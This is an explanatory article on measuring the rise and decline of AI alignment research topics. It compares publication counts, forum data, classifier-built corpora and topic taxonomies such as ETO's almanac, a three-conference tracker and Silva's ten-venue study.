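# Measuring the rise and decline of alignment research topics with publication counts, forum data, grants and surveys

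## What it means for a research topic to rise, decline or be abandoned

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. People in this young field often say that a topic has taken off, faded or died. Students choose subjects and funders move money based on such remarks, so it matters what evidence would show that a topic has died.

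In the comments under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a list of active research agendas, two readers disagreed about work on "control", meaning measures that keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. One thought that researchers were turning to control and concluded that "they are giving up on value alignment". The other saw the same work as an extra margin of safety. A count of control papers would not settle their disagreement, because they differed over what the shift meant.

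### Topics and where the work appears

Neither "alignment" nor "AI safety research" has an agreed definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions of "alignment", some of them incompatible, and that much current research uses a modest one, ensuring that AI behaves as intended. *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, explains that ETO found no authoritative definition of "AI safety research" and had to write its own. Each study draws its own boundary around the field, and its figures are hard to interpret without knowing where that boundary is.

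A topic is a research question or family of methods that a study counts as one category. Whoever runs the study decides how broad the categories are. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of papers at three large conferences, uses 17 categories. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into about 70 "agendas". According to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda may group work by similar methods, similar aims or a shared circle of leaders and collaborators. The basis for grouping matters when someone calls a topic dead, since people can drop a method and keep working on the question it was meant to answer.

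Six topics come up again and again in studies of the field:

- Interpretability is research on how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.
- Alignment training covers training methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans cannot easily check.
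- Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it can go wrong.
- Adversarial robustness research tries to keep systems behaving as intended when someone designs an input to make them fail.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents are and how they should reason and decide.

Work on these topics appears in several places, with very different barriers to entry. Researchers post preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, on the open repository arXiv. The main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) serve the same purpose as journals in other sciences and accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. A good deal of alignment research is never written up as a paper and appears instead as posts on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on the Alignment Forum, its more specialised sister site.

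Companies also publish their own reports. According to Arb Research, much of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, the long documents that accompany its new models. Outsiders do not see other work, such as internal experiments, shared drafts and conversations on private servers. Arb Research uses only public information and acknowledges that it mostly captures work on problems already clear enough for someone to write a paper about. A topic still at the stage of half-formed notes may therefore look smaller than it is.

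### Five things that "decline" can mean

A research topic declines when a specific measure of it falls over a specific period. People who say that a topic is declining usually state neither the measure nor the period, and they may have any of five measures in mind.

Output is the easiest to count. It is the number of items on the topic in a corpus, the set of papers or posts that a study covers. The count depends heavily on publication habits. One project can yield a single long paper or four short ones, and a group that switches from conference papers to blog posts will disappear from a conference corpus even if its research stays the same.

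The share is the count divided by all items in a stated total. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used it to compare 175 fields on arXiv. For field *i* in year *y* they computed

*f*(*i*, *y*) = *n*(*i*, *y*) / *N*(*y*),

where *n* is the number of articles in the field and *N* the number of all articles on arXiv that year. They needed the division because arXiv as a whole was doubling every six years, so that nearly any field would have seemed to be booming on raw counts. Machine learning has grown faster still. The three conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, and a topic that merely held its share over those years would have ended with about four and a half times as many papers.

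A topic's share can fall even as its researchers publish more each year, so they may not notice the decline. If a topic grows by 10% a year and the total by 30%, the topic's share is multiplied each year by 1.10/1.30, or about 0.85, a loss of about 15%. The result also depends on which total is used. A topic that grows faster than machine learning but slower than safety research as a whole will gain share among all machine learning papers and lose it among safety papers.

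A third measure is staff, usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two people working half time count as one. Outsiders can rarely make more than a rough guess. Arb Research estimates that one agenda has 10 to 50 FTE, so its staff could fall from 45 to 15 without changing the estimate. Departures may also be a poor early sign of decline. Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, reports an analysis of scientists' careers which found that few leave their original focus, and that those who do leave gradually. If alignment researchers behave the same way, a topic that has lost its appeal will fail to attract newcomers well before its veterans leave. They may leave sooner, however, since many work on short grants or for companies that can quickly reassign a team.

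Funding for a topic can fall some time before the other measures do, because researchers keep spending old grants. Funding is also hard to total. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to help funders see what others had paid for and how much they had spent, but reported that this "proves to be hard". The 2025 edition does not collate public funding figures.

The last of the five is belief, or how many researchers think the work is promising. Belief can fall within weeks of a disappointing result, long before anyone changes jobs. It can also stay high for a topic that hardly anyone works on because it is difficult or no one will fund it.

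### An invented case

Suppose that a topic has the following record at a group of conferences. All the numbers are made up.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 40 | 60 |
| All safety papers | 400 | 1,200 |
| All accepted papers | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Topic's share of safety papers | 10% | 5% |
| Topic's share of all accepted papers | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Full-time staff on the topic | 50 | 50 |

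A topic's output can rise by half while its share of safety research halves and the number of people working on it stays at fifty. Three observers could then correctly report that the topic has grown, declined or stayed the same, depending on which measure they used.

Output per person rose from 0.8 papers a year to 1.2, which could mean better tools or just shorter papers. The annual output of safety papers rose by 800 over the period, and only 20 of those were on this topic. That is 2.5% of the growth, compared with the topic's 10% share of papers at the start. Newcomers chose other topics, and a funder might reasonably act on what that shows about this topic's standing. It doesn't mean that people gave the question up, because the fifty researchers are still working on it.

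### Abandonment

Abandonment is a stronger claim than any of these. A question has been abandoned when people stop working on it under any name and no successor topic takes it over. In informetrics, the statistical study of publications, *Research dynamics* (2014) makes a related distinction by measuring a topic's popularity separately from its continuity. Most claims that a topic is dead rest on evidence about its popularity, although abandonment is a matter of continuity.

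The five measures track different things. A publication count can drop to zero because a group has stopped publishing, even if it is still working. Arb Research's review therefore lists organisations and agendas that had no public technical output that year but are "active otherwise" separately from those known to be inactive, which it puts in a "Graveyard". A paper count alone would show zero for both lists. For most of the agendas without output, the reviewers asked people involved whether they had missed something.

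A falling share is even weaker evidence, as the invented case shows. Staff can leave a topic but keep working on its question in a job with another title. Funding can end while volunteers, students or company employees continue the work. People sometimes keep working on an idea they expect to fail, because success would be very valuable or because nobody else is trying. A fall in any of these measures may reflect a new name, a merger with another topic, a move into private work or a question that researchers consider answered.

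Counts can also make a topic look active after everyone has stopped working on its original question. Papers that researchers finished before they quit continue to appear, and new authors can use a popular label for a different question.

A long decline also doesn't prove that a topic is near its end. Singh and colleagues divide the life of a field into creation, adoption, peak, early decay and late decay, and people still publish during late decay, which is the final 16% of the fitted curve. A single rise-and-fall curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields they analysed, but they had selected those 72 from 175 by requiring at least ten years of activity, a single wave of interest, and a peak at least three years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still climbing or that had faded and come back. Because the result covers only fields that had already peaked once, it can't be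 used to estimate how likely a topic now in decline is to stay there.

### What each kind of source can register

Evidence about a topic also arrives late, and the length of the delay varies widely. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, December 2025) had to leave out that year's NeurIPS and ICML papers because the official anthologies did not yet contain them. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of ten conferences, stops at 2025 for a similar reason. Citations take longer to appear. *Attention decay in science* (2015), which uses data from medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics, reports that in most fields a paper's yearly citations peak two to seven years after publication, though machine learning may well move faster.

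The delays below are rough, and they run from the moment when people change what they work on.

| Source | What it measures directly | How late it registers a change | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Work that reviewers accepted at the chosen venues | Several months to more than a year | Rejected or unsubmitted work, preprints, blog posts, company reports |
| Preprints | Papers that authors chose to post | Months | Work that nobody wrote up as a paper |
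| Forum posts and tags | Public discussion under a label | Days to weeks | Researchers who do not use the forums |
| Company reports | What a developer chose to disclose | Until the next report | Work that the company keeps to itself |
| Citations | Use of earlier papers in later ones | Years | Work that leads to no publication |
| Landscape reviews and headcounts | The reviewers' picture of who works on what | Up to a year, for an annual review | Private work, and changes smaller than the error in the estimate |
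| Grant databases | Awards by the funders listed | Soon for new money, up to years for a withdrawal | Company budgets, unpaid work |
| Surveys of researchers | What respondents say they think or do | At once, but only when someone runs a survey | What respondents do in practice, and the views of those who did not reply |

If everyone working on a topic quit in January, forum posts might thin out by February. Preprints would keep appearing into the spring as researchers wrapped up existing work, and a fair number of papers already under review would appear at that summer's conferences. Conference counts would not fall to zero until the following year, and a study that waited for official proceedings might not report this until the year after that. Citations to the topic's best-known papers could still be rising by then.

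## Deciding which papers count as safety research

Published counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Part of the gap comes from differences in dates and venues, and much of the rest from how people built the corpus and what they meant by "safety". These choices also affect trends. If a corpus covers recent papers less thoroughly than old ones, a topic will seem to decline even if researchers keep publishing on it at a steady rate.

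### Keyword search

The simplest method is to search a database for papers that contain certain words. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work, in November 2023. Each paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading abstracts and then full texts, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383, or about one in seven. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow field.

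Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for the word "robust", which in statistics commonly refers to handling noise and outliers in data. Papers on that topic form the largest group among the 383, so the conclusion that safety research reaches well beyond existential risk depends partly on this search term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed most preprints and all forum discussion.

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic wrote a separate query for each topic and adjusted it until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. That test can't detect relevant papers that the query missed. Their query for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or shut it down, required the word "risk", and their query for value alignment required "ethics". A mathematical paper on either topic might well use neither word. They left out verifiability because they couldn't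 find a query that gave clean results, so its absence isn't evidence of how many people worked on it.

The corpus also included a lot of older AI research. "Decision trees" appeared 1,017 times as a keyword and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, probably because the interpretability query matched any paper containing the words "interpretable" and "artificial intelligence".

Fixed queries are especially risky for measuring trends, because researchers change their vocabulary. If people who study reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it) adopt a new name for it next year, the number of papers matching an old query will fall even if they publish as many papers as before.

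Keywords can also serve as a first filter. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to screen the matching papers, which left 6,442. This screening could remove false matches, but it could not recover safety papers that used none of the listed terms.

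### Curated lists and citation trails

A curated list contains papers that knowledgeable people have chosen. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) started from a bibliography compiled in 2020. The team added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading, and ended with 707 alignment papers from arXiv. A list made this way has few irrelevant items and can include work that no index covers. Theirs also had 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 23 books and several hundred transcripts of talks. Such a list misses work that its compilers didn't know about or had stopped following.

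Citations can turn up papers that a list's compilers don't know about. In 2026 a LessWrong user asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find as many safety papers and lists of safety papers as it could, which gave about 350 "seed" papers. The user then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the seeds. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety research and then read them. The database later grew to nearly 4,000 papers.

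This method can find papers by researchers the builder doesn't know, if those papers cite the right work. It does badly with work outside the citation network. Readers soon noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research, and lacked two papers from an interpretability group with its own website. The builder also expected gaps for 2020 and 2021. Fewer seeds existed for a 2020 paper to cite than for a 2025 paper, so the 2020 paper will fail the three-citation test more often. Any growth curve drawn from the database will therefore be too steep.

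### Training a classifier on expert judgments

ETO's staff labelled a sample of papers for its Research Almanac, an online collection of research statistics, and ETO then trained a program to label papers the same way. ETO's definition of safety research covers work on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and parts of human-computer interaction, along with alignment. The definition excludes most privacy research and all research agendas. ETO says a paper is also less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or define questions for later research. Much agent foundations work does this, so even a broad definition of safety can miss a topic that alignment researchers consider central.

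According to ETO's *Documentation* for its underlying corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules for classifying papers, most of them based on particular words or dates, and trained a statistical model on the rules' combined results.

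Tested against the staff's labels, the model had a precision of 73.1%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 papers it flagged were not safety papers. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 safety papers. These errors partly cancel in the total, which would be about 9% too high (0.798/0.731 = 1.09) if the test papers resembled the whole corpus.

The model's test results probably don't hold for AI papers in general. ETO picked many of its test articles from places where safety papers were likely to appear. Safety papers are much rarer among AI papers in general, so the same model would make more mistakes there for every safety paper it found. Some of the rules also used the year of publication, which could have created part of any trend in the labels.

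ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation, which it says is 21% of the world total. That implies a world total of roughly 56,000 English-language articles (55,000 to 58,000, allowing for rounding). An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

The newer edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The earlier edition put the American share at 30%, or about 13,500 articles, while the newer figure is 11,829, so comparing the two editions would wrongly suggest that American output shrank by an eighth. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on where authors work, which is the most likely reason for the lower figure.

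### Two datasets built with language models

An LLM classifier is a large language model that follows written instructions to assign each paper to a category, usually from its title and abstract. It can classify every paper at a conference without a keyword filter. Silva preferred it to keywords because "alignment" can also mean matching up two images and "bias" can mean a statistical property. The model applies the same instructions to old and new papers, but the definition of safety research in those instructions largely determines which papers it counts.

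The three-conference tracker, a dataset from July 2026, covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the 55,794 papers into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, then gave each safety paper a topic and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the work.

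The builders separately searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders. They confirmed a connection for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve, so a corpus based on the output of known safety groups would have missed most of the retrieved papers.

The builders published their prompts, their data and the model's reasoning for each paper, and anyone can dispute a label. They revised the prompt until the results seemed fair to them, but their summary gives no error rate. They chose not to score papers for relevance to existential risk because they found language models poor at judging it. The count can therefore include papers that are only slightly related to this risk, which worries many people in the field.

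Silva's ten-venue study examined whether published safety research deals with harm to Black communities, when safety is defined as it is in leading AI companies' safety frameworks. Silva chose this narrow definition deliberately. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva put work on reliability and explainability for ordinary systems in a separate class so that routine improvements would not count as safety.

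This definition classes most work on social bias as ethics, so some of the findings about race would have followed from the definition alone. Silva addressed this with measures that don't depend on the classification, such as where papers about race appeared. The definition suits that inquiry but is a poor choice for measuring whether robustness research as a whole has declined.

Silva collected 69,344 papers and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract. They came from the main tracks of the conferences, without workshops or the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Classification had two stages:

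1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted all 69,290 papers into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Its instructions told it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because a later stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but could not recover a lost one. It put 3,172 papers in the safety class and 5,202 in ethics.
2. A newer version of the model reread those papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of difficult cases. It judged whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal. Silva dropped the side notes, leaving 2,182 confirmed safety papers.

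To test the labels, Silva ran samples through a model from another family, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether to confirm it at the second, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers pass the second stage, so labellers would often agree by chance. The 85% agreement and 0.46 kappa together imply chance agreement of about 72%. A statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels gives 0.79. Confirmation is still the weakest step, and it determines whether the total is 2,182 or as high as 3,172.

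One of the study's authors then read the papers on which the models had disagreed and assigned 131 labels, of which 96 (73%) matched the study's. The labels matched in 29 of 34 cases for the second stage but only 12 of 30 for the first. All 18 first-stage errors were papers that the study had kept and the author would have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the whole dataset.

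| | Three-conference tracker | Silva's ten-venue study |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | The same three, plus AAAI, three language-processing conferences and three ethics conferences |
| Years | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 2020–2025 |
| Papers classified | 55,794 | 69,290 |
| Safety papers | 2,328 (4.2%) | 2,182 (3.1%) |
| Test of the labels | Builders' own review while revising the prompt | A second model, then one human reader for the disagreements |
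| Data | Public | Promised once a venue accepts the paper |

The two projects started from almost the same ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers. For 2020 to 2025, the tracker has 41,114 papers and Silva has 40,885, a difference of less than 1%. If their safety counts for those conferences differ by much more than that, it is almost certainly because they classified papers differently.

### How far the boundary decides the answer

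Silva also compared the ten-venue labels with those from *Mind the Gap*, using 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. The two projects largely agreed about ethics: of 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, 81.1% received the same label from Silva. They disagreed about most of the safety papers. This is where the 1,882 papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety class ended up at the first stage of Silva's study:

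| Class in the ten-venue study | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Researchers still disagree about whether the papers in the reliability class count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller follow an older agenda that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification in safety. Silva suggests that readers who prefer this broader definition add the reliability class back in, which would raise the overlap to 58.3%.

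The inclusion of papers in general machine learning is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Silva attributes it to safety vocabulary used in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the word describes a cautious way of estimating rewards. If that is right, nearly a third of the broader safety class consists of papers that neither definition was meant to include. Because the comparison starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller had already found, it can't show how many safety papers their keywords missed.

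The way safety research is defined can also make its paper count grow. Under Silva's rules, research on attacks that fool a model counts as reliability if the model is a narrow image classifier and as safety if it is a language model or an agent. A researcher who moved from attacks on image classifiers in 2020 to attacks on chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count, even though the basic question had hardly changed.

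The gap between ETO and the tracker is larger still. The tracker has 585 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, about one for every 96 in ETO's implied total. Most of the difference comes from coverage, since ETO includes journals, preprints and many other conferences. Shares give a better idea of the effect of how each source defines safety research. Safety papers make up 2% of AI research in ETO for 2018 to 2023, about twice their 0.95% share of accepted papers in the tracker for 2019 to 2023, although the two totals cover different kinds of research.

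### A decline that came from data collection

In Kirchner and colleagues' hand-built corpus, the annual number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019. Taken at face value, the drop suggests that researchers had begun to abandon alignment, or at least to stop writing papers about it.

The authors doubted this because Alignment Forum posts were still increasing quickly over the same period. They suspected that their collection method was responsible. Coverage was good up to the date of their 2020 bibliography but thin afterwards, because they had been cautious about adding later papers.

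Kirchner and colleagues needed a way to find the missing papers without relying on anyone's memory. They used their 707 alignment papers as positive examples and, as negative examples, 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cited but that were not in the alignment set. The negative examples were hard to distinguish from alignment papers because they came from neighbouring areas of AI. A model called SPECTER converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. Kirchner and colleagues then trained a simple statistical classifier on 80% of the papers to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the other 20%.

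The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper higher than a random paper from the comparison group about three times out of four. Guessing would succeed half the time. The classifier also correctly rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted posts from the Alignment Forum.

The researchers then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's main AI section. They counted papers that scored above 75% as alignment research, choosing this cutoff after looking at the scores of forum posts and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers. With them included, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell, and increased about as fast as the number of forum posts.

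The repair is good evidence that the original decline was false, especially because the step that caused it is known. It is weaker evidence of the true growth rate, because the automatic additions outnumber the hand-picked papers by more than six to one and a classifier with an AUC of 0.75 lets through a fair number of irrelevant papers. ArXiv's AI section was also growing, so even a constant error rate would have added more irrelevant papers each year.

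### Checks before trusting a corpus

A few checks would catch most of these problems, and none of them requires rebuilding the corpus.

- Find the rule that decides whether the topic in question counts as safety, then recount with the neighbouring class included. If the trend reverses, it owes more to the boundary than to the research.
- Find out whether the collectors searched equally hard in every year. Warning signs include an old starting bibliography, a final year with a conference missing, and figures taken from different editions of a database.
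- Look for ten or twenty papers that clearly belong to the topic, from several years and from authors outside the compilers' circle. Gaps that cluster in one period will distort the trend.
- Read a random sample of the papers that the classifier kept and another of those it rejected, with early and late years separate. The first sample shows false positives, and only the second can show what is missing.
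- Compare the result with a source that someone collected by another method, as Kirchner and colleagues did with forum posts.

The samples need to be large because safety papers are rare. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the other papers in the three-conference tracker, it would add about 535 false positives, equal to almost a quarter of the safety total. False positives also make up a larger share of the count in early years. The tracker's 2019 count was nine safety papers out of 2,701, and an error rate of one in a thousand could account for about three of them. The same rate would account for only 11 of the 999 safety papers in 2026, so errors of this kind make growth look slower than it was.

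Reading samples requires the builders to release a label for each paper. The tracker's labels are already public. ETO can't publish its full corpus because some of the data is under commercial licence. However, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that runs ETO, offers its classifier's safety labels for papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work.

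## Sorting the papers into topics

A corpus shows how much safety research a set of venues published, but researchers also have to sort the papers by topic to find out whether one topic grew or shrank. Two common methods are to write a list of categories and assign each paper to one, or to have software group papers with similar abstracts and then name the groups by hand.

### Assigning papers to a fixed list

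Researchers call a fixed list of categories a taxonomy. Using one takes four steps.

1. Someone drafts the categories, often from published research agendas. Silva adapted 19 safety topics, arranged in seven groups, from Anthropic's recommended research directions and the 2025 Singapore Consensus.
2. They define each category and write rules for papers that could fit several. Silva's instructions worked through difficult cases such as "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.
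3. A person or an LLM classifier reads each title and abstract and picks the best fit.
4. Someone checks the labels, or at least a sample of them.

The last step, assigning each paper to a category, can change the results a lot. For *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed a category for each paper, and the reviewers overruled it where they disagreed. They put "Discovering Agents", a paper about what makes something an agent, under "safety by design". With Silva's list, it might well have gone under agent foundations. The reviewers acknowledged that the best category isn't always clear when a paper touches several areas.

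A taxonomy has the advantage of applying the same definitions to papers from 2020 and 2025, and readers can challenge definitions they disagree with. The labels still contain some randomness when a language model assigns them. Silva ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, at which the same model can give different answers for the same abstract.

### Letting software form the groups

Kirchner and colleagues grouped their arXiv papers and Alignment Forum posts without defining categories first. They again used SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called a vector. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

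They then applied a method called k-means, which needs the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The software places *k* centre points among the vectors and assigns every item to its nearest centre. It moves each centre to the average position of its items, reassigns the items, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

*J* = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the vector for item *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre nearest to it. The smallest possible *J* shrinks as *k* rises, and reaches zero when every item has a centre to itself, so it can't determine the right number of groups. Kirchner and colleagues plotted *J* against *k* and settled on five, a choice they describe as partly subjective.

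Last, they looked at who had written most in each group and chose a label for it. They found that the most common words in each group fitted its label.

| Name given to the group | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork for the field |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and stopping systems from acting against them |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
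| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic, military and ethical questions about advanced AI |

The group sizes add up to 3,201, but the team reports only 2,845 papers and posts from the two sources and doesn't explain the gap. The group names are also imprecise. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five groups, so the groups don't divide cleanly by author.

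A bigger problem for measuring trends is that the vectors reflect more than subject matter. Kirchner and colleagues found that forum posts and arXiv papers tended to sit in different regions, and that position also partly followed publication date. A group may therefore hold items that share a period's vocabulary, and it would shrink as that vocabulary went out of fashion, even if people kept asking the same questions in newer words. The team warns that similar wording doesn't imply a shared method or research agenda.

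They repeated the mapping after adding 4,621 arXiv papers and found the structure intact. The result is reassuring, but the test was not a hard one, because their classifier had selected those papers for resembling the original ones.

Some newer methods set the number of groups automatically, though people usually change it afterwards. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026), a survey of a different field, used software that found 115 topics, then had it merge them into 30 and then 20. Either merger could make a topic appear to die out. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), which applies the same kind of software to posts by AI agents, mentions two more drawbacks. The software gives each document only one topic, and it often sets aside a large share of documents as noise. If that share changes from year to year, so will every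 topic's count.

The 2025 Shallow Review, the list of about 70 research agendas, also tried automated clustering. According to its *Methodology* page, the result "wasn't very good". The team also asked a language model to revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, and was no happier with that. It ended up drawing the categories by hand and reclassifying the links one by one. The page gives no measurements, so this is the team's opinion about one attempt, but the team knew the papers well enough to recognise a bad grouping.

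### When 85% agreement is good and when it isn't

A second labeller can show how much a set of topic labels depends on who assigned them. In Silva's study, the main model and a checking model, Gemma, put 85% of papers in the same topic group. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's safety or ethics concern was central enough to keep the paper in the study. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for the topic groups but only 0.46 for centrality.

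The gap comes from chance agreement, the *p*ₑ in the formula for kappa. If two labellers ignored the abstracts and simply handed out labels at their usual rates, they would agree with probability

*p*ₑ = Σₖ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of papers to which each labeller gives label *k*. Silva's figures imply a *p*ₑ of about 0.12 for topic groups and 0.72 for centrality. The two kappas are then

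- topic group: (0.85 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.83
- centrality: (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

An agreement rate of 85% is much better evidence of careful reading for topics than for centrality. The centrality test has only two outcomes, and the main model passed 77% of papers, so two raters who were guessing would often agree. They would seldom agree on a topic, because the labels covered seven ethics groups and seven safety groups, the largest of which held 28% of the papers.

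The kappa of 0.83 is slightly too high because Silva told Gemma whether the main model had classed each paper as ethics or safety, which left only seven groups to choose from. Calculating chance agreement from the group sizes within each class gives about 26%, which lowers kappa to about 0.80, still a good result.

The test is less informative about individual safety topics. Its sample had only about 100 safety papers, of which probably one or two were on agent foundations. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same group, so a disagreement about which of the two a paper belonged to would have counted as agreement. The human check that Silva arranged didn't cover topic labels.

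### Two sets of totals

The three-conference tracker and Silva's study have the fullest topic counts, but they cover different papers. The tracker runs from 2019 into 2026, while Silva's study covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 999 (43%) are from 2026, which Silva's study doesn't cover.

| Topic | Tracker | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
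| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
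| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers, including topics not shown | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability ranks first in both the tracker and Silva's project, and agent foundations and control are very small in both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated projects, because all 17 of the tracker's categories reappear among Silva's 19 and both projects used DeepSeek models, which may make the same mistakes.

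Among the large topics, the two datasets disagree most on red-teaming and adversarial robustness. The tracker has almost as many papers on one as on the other, while Silva has more than three red-teaming papers for each one on robustness. But together the two topics make up 25.1% of the tracker's safety papers and 25.2% of Silva's. The match is partly luck, since the datasets cover different years and venues, but it suggests that both projects found a similar share of this work and divided it differently. A paper that attacks a chatbot and then proposes a defence, for example, could be counted under either topic. The combined figure is therefore better for following either topic across the two datasets.

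The counts for evaluations have a similar problem. The tracker has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, and Silva has 11. But Silva also has 91 papers on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and 13 on auditing, two categories with no counterpart in the tracker, which bring its total to 115.

Ratios are misleading for the smallest topics. The tracker has more than four times as many control papers as Silva, for example, but only seven more.

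### Which topic was largest in 2020?

The two projects also differ on the field's early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data for 2020, the group "interpretability and understanding" already made up 55.9% of safety papers.

The claims differ partly because the tracker's covers a single topic over three years, while Silva's covers 2020 alone and a group that also includes monitoring. Monitoring has only 18 papers in Silva's whole study, so the grouping can't matter much. The small numbers of papers matter more, since the tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020 and 105 for all three years. Silva has 34 for 2020, 19 of them in the interpretability group, and flags any year with fewer than 50 as unstable.

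The rules for older kinds of model are the most likely cause. Silva's rules exclude robustness research on image classifiers from safety, but they count interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when it uses a toy model. In 2020, before chatbots were widespread, much robustness research used image classifiers.

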